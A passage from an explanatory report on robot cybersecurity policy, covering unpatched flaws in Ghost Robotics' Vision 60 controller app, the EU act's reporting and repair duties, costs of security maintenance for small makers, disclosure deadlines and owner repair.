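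INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, lists three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app and says that no solution had been reported. The most direct flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without logging in. From there, an attacker could watch the cameras, steer the robot and use its emergency stop. Modern Robotics still reported no solution on 4 December, 130 days after INCIBE's notice.

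Neither case would clearly have required a report under the Act, even if the reporting duty had been in force. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) says the agency knew of no public exploitation, and INCIBE's advisory also lists none for the Vision 60. The repair duty would help more, but only for robots sold from December 2027. It might never help military users of the Vision 60, because the Act excludes products made or modified exclusively for defence or national security.

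### Who pays for repairs

Years of security maintenance can be expensive for a small robot maker. If it costs €100,000 a year, five years of support adds €10 to the cost of each robot for a company that sells 50,000, but €1,000 for one that sells 500. The smaller company also needs someone available to meet the 24-hour deadline.

Leaving flaws unrepaired has become more dangerous. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on robots used to require specialist knowledge, but that AI tools can now automate the work. Being rare and running unusual software therefore protects a small maker's robots less than it once did.

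Researchers have also tried to pressure makers through publicity. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which describes an earlier and separate database, sets a 90-day disclosure deadline for new flaws. This gives makers a reason to fix them before the details become public. If a maker misses the deadline, however, owners face a published flaw with no patch, and they may not be able to turn off the affected part of the robot.

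Owners could do some of the repairs themselves if makers allowed it. In *Small Wonder*, Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues (2021) took apart three industrial robots and found that being able to repair them also helped the team reduce security flaws early. They acknowledge that such repairs threaten makers' business model, and that full control of the hardware is itself a security risk. Secure boot adds to this conflict because it can also block owners' repairs. Under the Act, a maker that closes down and can no longer meet its duties must warn regulators and, as far as possible, its users, but nobody has to take over its updates. A maker could prepare for this by designing the robot to accept a second signing key, held by a trusted third party and released only if the company closes.
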